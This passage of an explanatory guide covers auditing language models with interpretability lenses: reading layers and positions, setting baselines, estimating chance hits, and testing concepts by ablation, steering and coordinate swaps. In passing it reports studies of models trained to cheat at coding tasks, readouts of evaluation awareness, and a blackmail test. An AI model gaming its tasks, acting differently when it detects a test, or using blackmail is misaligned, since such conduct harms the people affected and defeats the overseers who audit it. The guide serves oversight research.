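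5. Choose the layers and positions to read.
6. Choose the words to look for, in all their forms.
7. Reduce the readouts to one number per prompt.
8. Compare that number with a baseline.

Gurnee and colleagues did all this for ten messages in which a user innocently describes something hazardous, such as sanding old paint without a respirator. They looked for the words "danger", "unsafe", "warning" and "toxic". At each position in the user's message, they took the median rank over the middle layers, then kept the best result from any position. As a baseline, they ran the same messages through the base model, the model before its training as an assistant. The words ranked at or near the top in the assistant but usually not in the base model, although the same concepts appeared in both once they began to reply.

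### Fixing the prompt and saving the states

Mentioning a concept in the prompt is often enough to put it in the readout. In the copying experiments described earlier, Gurnee and colleagues compared prompts that told the model to think about something with prompts that merely named it. Naming the concept brought its word to the top of the readout in most trials, and telling the model to think about it added only a little. Telling the model not to think about it left the rate roughly unchanged. An auditor who asks a model whether it is hiding something should therefore expect words like "hiding" in the readout, even if the model is hiding nothing.

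The question that comes before a passage also affects the readouts. In a passage that called for an adjective next, the word "adjective" appeared at three positions when the researchers asked the model what part of speech would come next, but never when they asked it to predict the next word. Readings from two prompts are therefore comparable only if the surrounding instructions are the same.

Saving the states requires software that can access the model's internal values. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) presents a toolkit that does this for the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 families and works with Hugging Face's standard model library. The toolkit applies the logit lens, draws heatmaps and can process many prompts in one run. It can save a layer's values at four points: after attention, at the intermediate residual stream, at the output of the multi-layer perceptron, and at the output of the whole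 layer. The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses read the last of these. Decoding the output of the multi-layer perceptron instead shows only what that component contributes.

Gurnee and colleagues published code for fitting and applying the J-lens, along with their test prompts. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe several other options in *PatchLens*. TransformerLens and NNsight are libraries for reading and changing a model's states, and both require some knowledge of how language models work in the programming framework PyTorch. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs large open models on shared computers, so researchers don't need their own hardware to run them. PatchLens is a browser tool that applies the logit lens to models on NDIF, from GPT-2 up to the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and it requires no programming. It doesn't offer the tuned or Jacobian lens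 because these must be fitted separately for every model.

Normalisation is easy to get wrong. It rescales the state and usually also multiplies each dimension by a learned weight, so leaving it out can change the ranking of the words as well as their probabilities. Applying it twice can also distort the result. A simple check is to apply the logit lens to the state after the last layer. If the result doesn't match the model's actual output, the code is wrong.

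### Choosing layers

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth, and report results for 25 evenly spaced layers. In roughly the first third, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Between about layers 38 and 92, they show concepts the model is working with. In the last few layers, they show the next token. An auditor looking for unspoken concepts would therefore read the middle range.

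Several measurements put the boundaries in about the same places, and an auditor can make them on ordinary text without knowing any right answers:

- **Next-token accuracy** is how often the model's actual next token is among the lens's top words. In Sonnet 4.5 it was near zero in most of the early layers, rose slowly through the middle and jumped in the last few.
- **Excess kurtosis** is a statistic that is high when a few words score far above all the others. It was near zero in the first third, then rose, and fell again near the end.
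- **Persistence** is how often the same word stays on top at nearby positions, compared with positions in shuffled order. It was highest in the middle, since a topic lasts longer than a single word.

All three measurements use the J-lens, so they can't show whether the early layers lack readable concepts or the lens fails to read them. The researchers therefore looked for the lower boundary without the lens. They gave the model sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", with a mixture of two countries' input vectors in place of a country's name. In the early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country to the other as they changed the proportions. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at some threshold. The model seems to change how it handles information at that depth, but a better lens might still find words in earlier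 layers, as the R-lens results suggest.

These numbers describe one model, and Gurnee and colleagues report that the transition is more gradual in some others. In the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, the same percentages would correspond to roughly layers 13 to 31. "Spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24, within that range. But Wang describes layers 5 to 15 of the 32-layer Llama-2-7B as already establishing the context of a prediction, and the equivalent of layer 5 in Sonnet 4.5 would be well inside the noisy range. Wang's description rests on a logit-lens heatmap for one prompt, so it is weak evidence about Llama. Still, an auditor can't assume that Sonnet's range applies to another model. They can repeat the measurements above, or try a few prompts with a known intermediate concept and note where it appears.

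### Choosing positions

If the question is about a reply, a natural place to read is just before the reply begins. In a test on models trained to cheat at coding tasks, Gurnee and colleagues compared readings at the colon after "Assistant", at the word "I" when they forced the reply to start with it, and averaged over the first 20 tokens of the model's own reply. Words related to deception were most common at "I" and less common in the average.

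Reading a single position can miss a concept that is present one or two words away. In a version of the copying task, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits and also to work out 3² − 2. The fruit words appeared on "ook", part of "crookedly", and the answer to the sum appeared on the next word, "on". Anyone who had read only "ook" would have concluded that the model was ignoring the sum. Across many such trials, when one topic was in the top ten at a position, the other was there only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that took the two readings from different prompts.

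The model's states at punctuation are also worth reading. Gurnee and colleagues trained a second model to describe the states of Claude Haiku 4.5 in short phrases. At most positions, the phrases were guesses about the upcoming text, but at full stops, line breaks and the tags that close a message, they were often comments on the situation.

### Choosing words

A lens scores tokens, and a word can correspond to several tokens or to none. Many vocabularies have one token for "spider" at the start of a text and another for "spider" after a space, and capital letters create more versions. An auditor who checks only one version may miss the word.

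A space at the end of a prompt causes a related problem. The model then has to continue with a token that doesn't begin with a space, which can change its prediction completely. Two of the ten people who tried an early version of PatchLens lost confidence in it after stray spaces produced misleading results. Lincroft and colleagues then changed the tool to clean up the spacing automatically.

Longer words often appear only as fragments. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, the J-lens showed "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A search for "blackmail" would have found nothing, while a search for "black" would also find references to the colour. Fragments can also be ambiguous to a human reader. In a workshop held by Lincroft and colleagues, a student looked for gender stereotypes by giving a model the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked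 highly at several intermediate layers, but the final layer produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot". "Steward" might be a complete word or the start of "stewardess", which would be much better evidence of a stereotype. Continuing the text could show which word "co" begins, but it could not settle the meaning of "steward", because the model generates text only from its final layer.

A concept can also appear in another language. When Claude Opus 4.5 read some fabricated search results in English, its readout included the Chinese character for "fake" next to the English word. And one token can have several meanings. "Fictional" may appear because the model regards its situation as invented, or because someone is discussing a novel. Gurnee and colleagues suggest asking another language model to read the context and discard cases like the second.

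Adding fragments, translations and synonyms to a word list makes an auditor less likely to miss a concept, but it also makes chance matches more likely.

### Rank, probability or a comparison with control words

Rank is the easiest measure to understand, and it allows comparisons between layers whose scores have different scales. But some word always ranks first, even in a noisy readout. Probability shows how much weight the lens gives a word, but it also depends on the scores of the other words, as with "the" in the toy model. In a real readout, "fake", "false" and "fraud" can split the probability between them even when all three reflect the same idea.

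A comparison with control words avoids this problem. If $s(w)$ is the lens's score for word $w$, the softmax gives

$$\log p(w) = s(w) - \log \sum_v e^{s(v)}$$

The last term is the same for every word in a readout. It therefore cancels when an auditor takes the average log-probability of the chosen words $W$ and subtracts the average for a set of control words $C$:

$$D = \underset{w \in W}{\text{mean}}\,\log p(w) - \underset{c \in C}{\text{mean}}\,\log p(c) = \underset{w \in W}{\text{mean}}\,s(w) - \underset{c \in C}{\text{mean}}\,s(c)$$

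Gurnee and colleagues use a score of this form for evaluation awareness, with two chosen words and 100 unrelated control words such as "recipe" and "guitar". Some words score higher than others on almost any text, so a score of zero is not necessarily neutral. Ordinary conversations averaged about 1 on their score, so an auditor can learn little from a single value without knowing the typical score in normal use.

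An auditor still has to combine the readouts into one number per prompt, and the method can change the result. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model long lists of unrelated words and checked which ones were in the readout's top 25 at each comma. About six of the words read so far appeared in at least one middle layer, but only one or two appeared at a single layer. Taking the best rank across layers helps find brief appearances, but it is also more likely to pick up accidental ones than taking a median or an average.

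### How often a word appears by chance

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and every readout is a random list of 25 of them. A given word then has a 25 in 100,000 chance, or 0.00025, of being in any one list. Reading 15 layers at 50 positions gives 750 lists, so the probability that the word appears at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00025)^{750} \approx 0.17$$

An auditor looking for one word would find it about 17% of the time in readouts that contain no information. With 28 words, the average number of hits is 28 × 750 × 0.00025 = 5.25, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. In a transcript of 5,000 tokens, the same 28 words would average about 525 hits.

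In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used 28 tokens to represent a model's recognition that it was in an artificial test. The list included "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", as well as fragments such as "hypoth" and "bench". They chose the tokens from those that had appeared in the top 20 somewhere in the readouts of their six test prompts. This was reasonable for their purpose, which was to find directions to remove from the model. However, it would be circular to count the same tokens on the same prompts as evidence that the model recognised the test, because a token had to appear in those readouts to be on the list.

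Real readouts are not random lists, so the calculation can be wrong in either direction. Some words appear far more often than others. A word that appears in 1% of all readouts would appear about seven or eight times on average in 750 independent lists, and at least once more than 99.9% of the time. Neighbouring readouts also resemble each other, because a layer changes only part of the state and a topic can last for many words. If the random word in the first example always appeared in blocks of ten lists, it would turn up in only about 2% of readings, but the auditor would then see it ten times and might find that convincing.

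This affects how much weight repetition deserves. When Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI auditing agent access to the J-lens, they told it to treat each readout as a bag of ideas, look for families of related words, and trust an idea more if it appeared at several layers or nearby positions. This advice helps rule out isolated noise, but ten appearances in adjacent layers are much weaker evidence than ten in separate transcripts.

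### Measuring the baseline

Because no simple formula describes real readouts, the auditor has to measure how often the chosen words appear when the concept should be absent. The easiest way is usually to use a matched prompt. In the Tylenol example, changing only the dose changed "safe" to "unsafe", so neither the user's cheerful tone nor the mention of a medicine can explain the difference.

An auditor can also use a comparison model to check whether the reading comes from the training under investigation. The base model's readout at the word "is" contained "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses, with no judgement about safety. For a fine-tuned open model, the original version is often available and makes a good comparison. Both models should receive identical text, including any part of the reply the auditor wrote in advance.

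Counting prompts or transcripts is safer than counting individual readouts. Suppose "fake" appears at least once in the readouts from 30 of 40 suspicious transcripts. If it also appears for 28 of 40 matched ordinary transcripts, the result is weak evidence, however often the word appears in each. If it appears for only 4 of the ordinary ones, the difference is hard to attribute to chance.

Ideally, the auditor writes down the words before looking at any readouts. This is easy in an experiment where the researcher has planted the behaviour, but in a real audit nobody may know which words matter. In that case, the auditor can explore one set of transcripts freely, fix a list of words, and count them in a second set not used to choose them. The same rule applies to the choice of layer, position and cut-off.

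The auditor should also report the readouts that made no sense. Gurnee and colleagues say they can interpret most readouts in the middle layers of the models they studied, but can't explain the top words in others. Those words may be noise, concepts with no single-token name, or real content that the researchers failed to recognise. The researchers haven't measured how common such readouts are. Without that number, a reader who sees six clear examples can't tell how many readouts were examined to find them.

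### How a display can mislead

Lens grids are familiar to researchers but can confuse other people who have to act on an audit. Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop where 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B. Ten of them had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, and the group struggled to connect the grid to the model's residual stream. They were also surprised that the model makes a prediction at every position, since a chatbot shows only a finished reply. Nine of the ten students who completed the exercise found something potentially interesting in their own prompts, but one of them was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions" about the model in general.

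The layout varies between tools. In nostalgebraist's grids, each column is a position and each row is a layer. PatchLens swaps the rows and columns, so someone switching between the two can easily read a grid in the wrong direction. Large models also have too many layers to fit on a screen, and PatchLens lets users skip some. Showing every fifth layer of Gemma 3 4B, starting from layer 0, would leave out all three layers in which "Spiders" ranked first.

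Lincroft and colleagues then tested PatchLens on 61 people with no formal background in AI. They gave PatchLens to 32 of them and Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how GPT-2 works, to the other 29. On a 13-question test about how language models produce text, the PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the PatchLens group rated its own understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 against 3.30. On a common scale, the PatchLens group's ratings were higher than its test results on six of nine topics, compared with one for the Transformer Explainer group.

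One of the widest gaps concerned the difference between a model being confident and being correct, which matters to anyone who reads probabilities from a grid. The evidence is indirect, because the test covered general knowledge and did not ask people to interpret readouts. But the PatchLens group also found its tool less mentally demanding, and a display that feels easy to use might make people overestimate what they have learned from it.

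PatchLens displays its readouts beside an explanation of what the logit lens can and cannot show, because Lincroft and colleagues expect people to overlook a warning placed elsewhere. An audit report could likewise print its baseline, the readout from the matched prompt, beside the readout that raised concern.

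## Testing whether the model uses what the lens shows

A good baseline can tie a word in a readout to what an auditor is investigating, but it can't show that the model uses the word, because models also store information they may never use. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses Anthropic invited from outside experts. In the earlier prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the model retrieves "Chicago" as well as "basketball" when it reaches his name. "Chicago" may still be readable in the state when the model answers, but the answer doesn't depend on it.

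To test whether a word the lens shows affects the output, a researcher changes the model's intermediate state, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the output with that of an unaltered run.

### Three ways to change a state

Each method starts from the direction the lens assigns to a word. For the logit lens, this is the word's row in the unembedding matrix. For the J-lens, it is the word's row in the product $W_U J_\ell$, so the direction changes from layer to layer.

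Ablation removes the word's direction from the state. If $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1, the new state is

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v - m)\,\hat v$$

where $m$ is the amount to leave behind. Setting $m$ to zero removes the direction completely. Belrose and colleagues instead set it to the average over a sample of text, a method known as mean ablation, which keeps the state closer to what the later layers normally receive.

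Steering adds the direction $v$ with a chosen strength $\alpha$, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the state away from the word:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The two versions of the original toy model show what each method can reveal. In both, the state after layer 1 is (1.5, 0.5) and layer 2 adds (−1, 1.5). In one version, however, layer 2 adds this only if the first number is above 1, so the addition depends on "Mars". If the first number averages 0.5 over ordinary text, mean ablation sets it to 0.5.

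| Change after layer 1 | State that layer 2 receives | Probability of "red" if layer 2 depends on "Mars" | Probability of "red" if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ablate "Mars" | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Add the "Mars" direction once | (3.5, 0.5) | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Ablation distinguishes the two versions, but it changes the output in both. Even when layer 2 doesn't use "Mars", the first number still passes straight through to the final scores, where it competes with "red". A change in the output is therefore not enough evidence, and the researcher has to predict which way the output should change if the model uses the word. Steering toward "Mars" can't distinguish the versions here at any strength, because the first number is already above 1 and raising it further leaves layer 2 adding the same vector in both.

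Gurnee and colleagues mostly use a third method, the coordinate swap, which exchanges the strengths of two words and leaves the rest of the state alone. If $v_s$ is the direction of the word to replace and $v_t$ is the direction of its replacement, they put the two side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and calculate

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. It gives the two strengths, $c$, that best account for the state, and $\sigma$ swaps them. For example, let the direction for "spider" be (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" be (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the state be (3.6, 0.8, 5). This state contains 3 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant". After the swap, it contains 1 unit of "spider" and 3 of "ant", so it becomes (2.8, 2.4, 5). The third number stays the same because both directions are zero there.

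The pseudoinverse corrects for the overlap between the "spider" and "ant" directions. Multiplying the state by the "ant" direction alone would give "ant" a strength of 2.8 instead of 1, because much of "spider" would count as "ant". It corrects only for these two words, so a swap can still change the strength of a third word, such as "insect", whose direction overlaps with either of them.

### The first tests, on the tuned lens

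A lens with millions of trained numbers might learn to predict the output from some pattern in the states that the model itself ignores. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens for this problem with a method they call causal basis extraction. They define the influence of a direction $v$ as the average distance that the lens's output moves when they ablate it:

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h, v))\big)\big]$$

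In this formula, $f$ is the lens and $r(h, v)$ is the state after mean ablation of $v$. A search finds the direction with the most influence, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. The researchers then ablate the same directions in the model and measure how much its actual output changes.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, about three-quarters of the way through the model, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction affected the lens strongly but the model weakly. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, since even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

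Two outputs can change by the same amount but in different ways, so Belrose and colleagues also measured what they call stimulus-response alignment. If a change to the state doubles the lens's probability for "dog", it should have a similar effect on the model's probability for "dog". At each layer, they replaced the part of the state that lies along the ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from a randomly chosen text. This method, called resampling ablation, uses only values that the model has produced. They compared the change in the lens's distribution with the change in the model's, using a score similar to a cosine. In Pythia 160M, the alignment grew toward the later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

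These tests are good evidence that the tuned lens relies on much the same information as the model does when predicting the next token. They are weaker evidence about any single word in a readout, because the search picks directions by their influence, whether or not they stand for a word. The tuned lens's advantage is in next-token prediction, the task it was built for. When Gurnee and colleagues altered the states of Claude models, J-lens directions had larger effects than those of the other lenses.

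### What the J-lens's definition already guarantees

In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" at every position, the model answered "Rugby". Similar swaps in fourteen categories, such as languages, countries and animals, reliably moved the new word from outside the top ten toward the top of the model's output.

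We should have expected this result, because the J-lens direction $v$ for "Rugby" is defined as the one that, on average, makes the model more likely to say "Rugby". If we ignore the final normalisation, a small push $\delta$ changes the word's score by about $v \cdot \delta$ on average, so a small push along $v$ raises the score on average. The experiment shows that the effect also holds for this prompt and for a fairly large push.

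The timing of the effect is more informative. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its internal state, and asked what it detected. When they added the direction for "lightning" throughout the user's message, the model replied that it had detected lightning. The word appeared only where the reply named the thought, so adding the direction had not simply made the model output "lightning" at the first opportunity. The model named the added concept in most trials of this kind.

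The researchers also wanted to know whether J-lens directions matter more than other parts of the state that carry the same concept. They built a vector for each concept without using the J-lens, by recording the model's state just before it replied to "Tell me about" followed by the concept and subtracting the average state for 100 other concepts. They then found the combination of 16 J-lens directions closest to this vector. That combination accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

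Next, they repeated the swaps from the sport experiment with each part in turn, after rescaling every change to the same size:

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new word reached the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens directions | 88% |
| The inside part of the concept vector | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

Even the 5% might depend on the J-lens directions, because later layers could recognise the concept from the remainder and write it back into those directions. To check this, the researchers held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their values from an unaltered run, at every layer and position. The remainder's effect then fell to zero.

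The definition of the J-lens also explains part of this result. The remainder is what is left after subtracting the closest J-lens directions, so it is nearly at right angles to them. When we push along it, $v \cdot \delta$ is close to zero, so we should expect little effect on whether the model says the word. The experiment shows that this holds at realistic strengths and that the other 93% doesn't strongly affect the model's answer in some other way. But it can't show that J-lens directions have a special role in anything besides saying words.

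Gurnee and colleagues report that J-lens directions in the middle layers drive the next multi-layer perceptron up to about ten times as strongly as random directions do. In another of the invited responses, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors make the related objection that a method that selects directions for their effect on the output is likely to find directions with large internal effects, even if each one works in a different way. They still consider the findings significant, because nobody could have predicted from the definition everything these directions turned out to do.

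### Swapping a step that the model never writes

The circularity is much less of a problem when the swapped word and the predicted answer are different. In the prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", and the model's answer changed from "8" to "6". The J-lens is defined so that a push toward "ant" makes the model more likely to say "ant", but this definition doesn't guarantee any effect on "6".

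Other swaps worked in the same way. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. In another task, the model had to count the characters in each line of a passage and give only the first letter of the number, spelled out. It correctly answered "F" for a number in the forties. After a swap that turned every count in the forties into one in the sixties, it answered "S".

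The researchers tested such swaps on 50 two-step factual questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original concept. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A swap can change the answer even if the model never used the swapped concept as a step. Suppose the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. Swapping "France" for "China" would then also turn most of "Paris" into "Beijing". Nanda considers this the main alternative explanation for successful swaps on factual questions. To test it, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer directly, at different depths in Sonnet 4.5. If the intermediate swap worked only because it contained some of the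 answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap instead took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, which fits a model that works out the country first and the capital later.

The same check gave a different result on another model. Nanda and two junior researchers fitted a J-lens to the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts. On two-step facts, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always had a larger one. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. Even if that is right, the claim about intermediate steps remains unconfirmed for factual questions on this model. The group reproduced Anthropic's results on questions in other languages and on misspelled words, but not those on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because of their own mistakes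 or because Qwen is a weaker model.

Nanda finds another of Anthropic's examples harder to explain away. The prompt listed a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and said that the last outcome had made the model either happy or sad. It then asked the model to consider whether to repeat or switch and to reply with one letter. At the final full stop, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, although both prompts mentioned both strategies. Swapping the directions for these two sets of words between the prompts reversed the model's choice both times, and there is no obvious reason why the direction for "switch" would already contain the letter B.

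Gurnee and colleagues repeated the split into an inside part and a remainder for these unspoken steps. To represent a concept such as China, they averaged the model's states over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. About 10–15% of the variance lay within 25 J-lens directions. Across 90 two-step questions, swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping pure J-lens directions (60%). Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-lens coordinates fixed.

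This is stronger evidence than the sport experiment, because the answers are not the words that define the directions. The remainder also has more effect here, at 28% against 5%. The drop to 6% suggests that most of the remainder's influence passes through the J-lens directions. Clamping stops the new concept from entering those directions, but it also keeps the old concept there at full strength, which continues to favour the original answer and may account for some of the drop.

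### When the intervention itself misleads

Ablating one word's direction can also affect other words. In the toy model, ablating "Mars" lowers the score of "the" from 2 to 1, because the two directions overlap. In a real model, a large drop in performance might mean only that the researcher has damaged the state.

A common control is to ablate the same number of random directions in the same layers. This is a weak test unless the changes are also the same size, because the state may contain very little along a random direction, so removing it does no harm. It also helps to include a task that the ablation should not affect. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position. In the version that covered the most layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were essentially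 unaffected, so the ablation had not simply broken the model. Performance on mathematics problems also dropped much less when the model could write out its working.

The same kind of control works for components of the model. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads (the units that copy information between positions) that were best at copying J-lens directions. The model then reported an added concept such as "lightning" 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce this rate.

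Ablation can also remove too little. Nanda expects J-lens directions to be noisy approximations of the model's own directions, so removing one takes away only a fraction of the concept. Researchers can compensate by steering away from the word, but this also pushes the model's state along any error in the direction. His group found ablation too weak for some Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean", which appeared in Qwen's readouts on ambiguous sentences. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unaltered model recognised the pun. Ablating the tokens had almost no effect, but when the group steered away from them, the model praised the nutritional value of eggs instead.

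The ablation and steering results are hard to reconcile. The ablation may have left most of the concept in place, or the steering may have disrupted the model in some other way. The group had picked the prompts by hand and raised the steering strength to just below the point where the text became incoherent. Nanda calls the finding preliminary.

Ablation results are also harder to interpret when the model writes a long reply. Ablating a word's direction may just stop the model from writing that word, and everything it writes afterwards will then be different. Nanda raises this concern about Anthropic's removal of evaluation awareness in a blackmail test, which a later section describes. Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring only the next token, or by not ablating the directions of words the model was already about to say. Gurnee and colleagues took the second approach when they ablated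 the ten strongest directions.

In at least one case, ablating a word's direction made a model more likely to say the word when told to avoid it. Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment in which Claude read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and was asked to name either the country or a different one. Ablating "France" in the later part of the middle layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Ablating it in the earlier part left the model almost as able to name France when asked, but it said "France" about five times as often when told to name a different country. At that depth, the direction seems to help the model avoid saying the word. Ablating it across all the middle layers would have mixed the two effects.

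A swap that changes nothing is also hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swaps to sixteen kinds of question, such as the capital, language or continent of a country, and succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Most failures occurred where the original word's direction was only weakly present in the state, especially with number words. The model may handle small numbers without using these directions, or it may use directions that don't match any single token. An auditor whose swap fails should check how strongly the original word was present before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept.

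## Tracing where an answer forms or goes wrong

Suppose a developer finds that a model completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with the wrong name. To reach the right answer, Yoko Ono, the model has to work out that John Lennon performed the song. The output doesn't show which step failed. A prediction trajectory can help, because the developer can see at which layers "Lennon", "Ono" and the wrong name each rise or fall.

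The question comes from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), a study of six open models from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia families. Before tracing a wrong answer, the researchers checked that the model knew both facts separately, since otherwise there is no faulty reasoning to trace. They also discarded questions that the model could answer with part of the wording missing. If a model completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", it may have memorised a link between the song and Ono and answered without identifying Lennon. A developer can make the same checks, and should take the same readings on a similar question that the model answers correctly.

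The trajectory may then show that "Lennon" never appears, that "Lennon" appears but "Ono" doesn't follow, or that "Ono" ranks first until the wrong name replaces it. Each pattern suggests a different fault, but only an intervention can rule out other causes.

### The intermediate concept never appears

If "Lennon" appears at no layer or position, the model may have failed to retrieve him, or the lens may have missed him. Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes, which copies a state into a second prompt and has the model describe what the state represents. Unlike a lens, it can produce a full name. They applied it at every layer to the last token of the song title, or its equivalent in other questions. On questions the models answered correctly, Patchscopes found the intermediate person or thing at that position in only 46–75% of cases, depending on the model.

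The logit lens would probably miss more than Patchscopes. In the early layers, Patchscopes recovered names that were not among the top words when the researchers applied the unembedding matrix directly.

To check whether the lens missed the concept, the developer can run Patchscopes on the failing question. If the model describes John Lennon, the information was there. If it doesn't, the developer can supply the concept, either by steering toward "Lennon" or by copying in the state from a prompt that names him. If the answer changes to "Ono", the later layers could complete the second step once they had its input. Any push toward famous musicians might bring up "Ono", though, so the test is worth repeating with a different musician to see whether the model names that musician's spouse, as it should.

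### The concept appears but the answer does not follow

Biran and colleagues also collected questions that a model got wrong even though it answered correctly about each of the two facts separately. They could decode the intermediate concept in 41–78% of these failures. For LLaMA 3 8B, the rate was 46% for both right and wrong answers, so a failure to retrieve the concept does not seem to explain that model's errors.

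The researchers suggest that the concept sometimes appears too late. A transformer runs through its layers once, and different layers can retrieve different facts. If "Lennon" becomes available only after the layers that could retrieve his spouse, the model can't go back to them. The evidence that the concept appears later in failures is mixed. In LLaMA 3 8B, it first appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failures and layer 8.9 in successes, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier in failures.

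For a more direct test, the researchers copied the state from a later layer back into an earlier layer at the same position, so that the layers in between processed it again. This "back-patching" corrected 32–66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. But a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, so some corrections may come only from trying so many changes. To check this, a developer could choose one pair on a first set of questions, test it on a second set, and compare the result with that of copying states from unrelated prompts.

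The concept may instead be readable but unused, like "Chicago" in the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport. A coordinate swap can test this by replacing "Lennon" with another musician. If the model then names that musician's spouse, the later layers do use the concept, and the model probably failed to retrieve Lennon's spouse. If the answer doesn't change, the concept may never have reached the last position, where the model gives its answer. Biran and colleagues checked for this transfer by blocking attention from the last position to the end of the song title, seven layers at a time. Combining this test with two decoding methods, they detected information reaching the last position in 71–97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

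In more recent work on a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues also found intermediate steps appearing in sequence. They used the J-lens to follow the model's work on the sum "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7". The number 21 reached first place around layer 71 on their 0–100 scale, 42 followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, reached first place only in the final layers. Copying states between runs showed that the computation depended on the same depths. The model got this sum right, so the result doesn't show that late steps cause errors. On two-step factual questions, the swaps that worked on Claude gave unclear results on Qwen 3.6 27B (see the previous section).

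### The right answer appears and is then overtaken

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, produced this pattern deliberately. They gave models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, such as sorting sentences by sentiment, followed by a new item to classify. In one version every label was correct, and in another they consistently switched the labels, so that every positive sentence was labelled "negative" and vice versa. They tested 11 models on 14 datasets and used the logit lens to measure accuracy at each layer. They compared each label's probability with its typical value across the dataset, so that a general preference for one label would not distort the results.

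In the early layers, accuracy was similar with true and false examples. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the two curves separated between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. Accuracy then tended to rise with true examples and fall with false ones. The researchers also measured what happened when they removed the later layers entirely:

| Model | True examples: full model | True examples: late layers removed | False examples: full model | False examples: late layers removed |
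|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54.2% | 53.7% | 42.0% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J | 65.5% | 64.0% | 37.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 61.7% | 62.2% | 45.2% | 46.1% |

In GPT-J, removing the late layers clearly helped, but it recovered only a little over a third of the accuracy lost to the false examples. In GPT-NeoX, the gain was less than one percentage point and could be due to chance.

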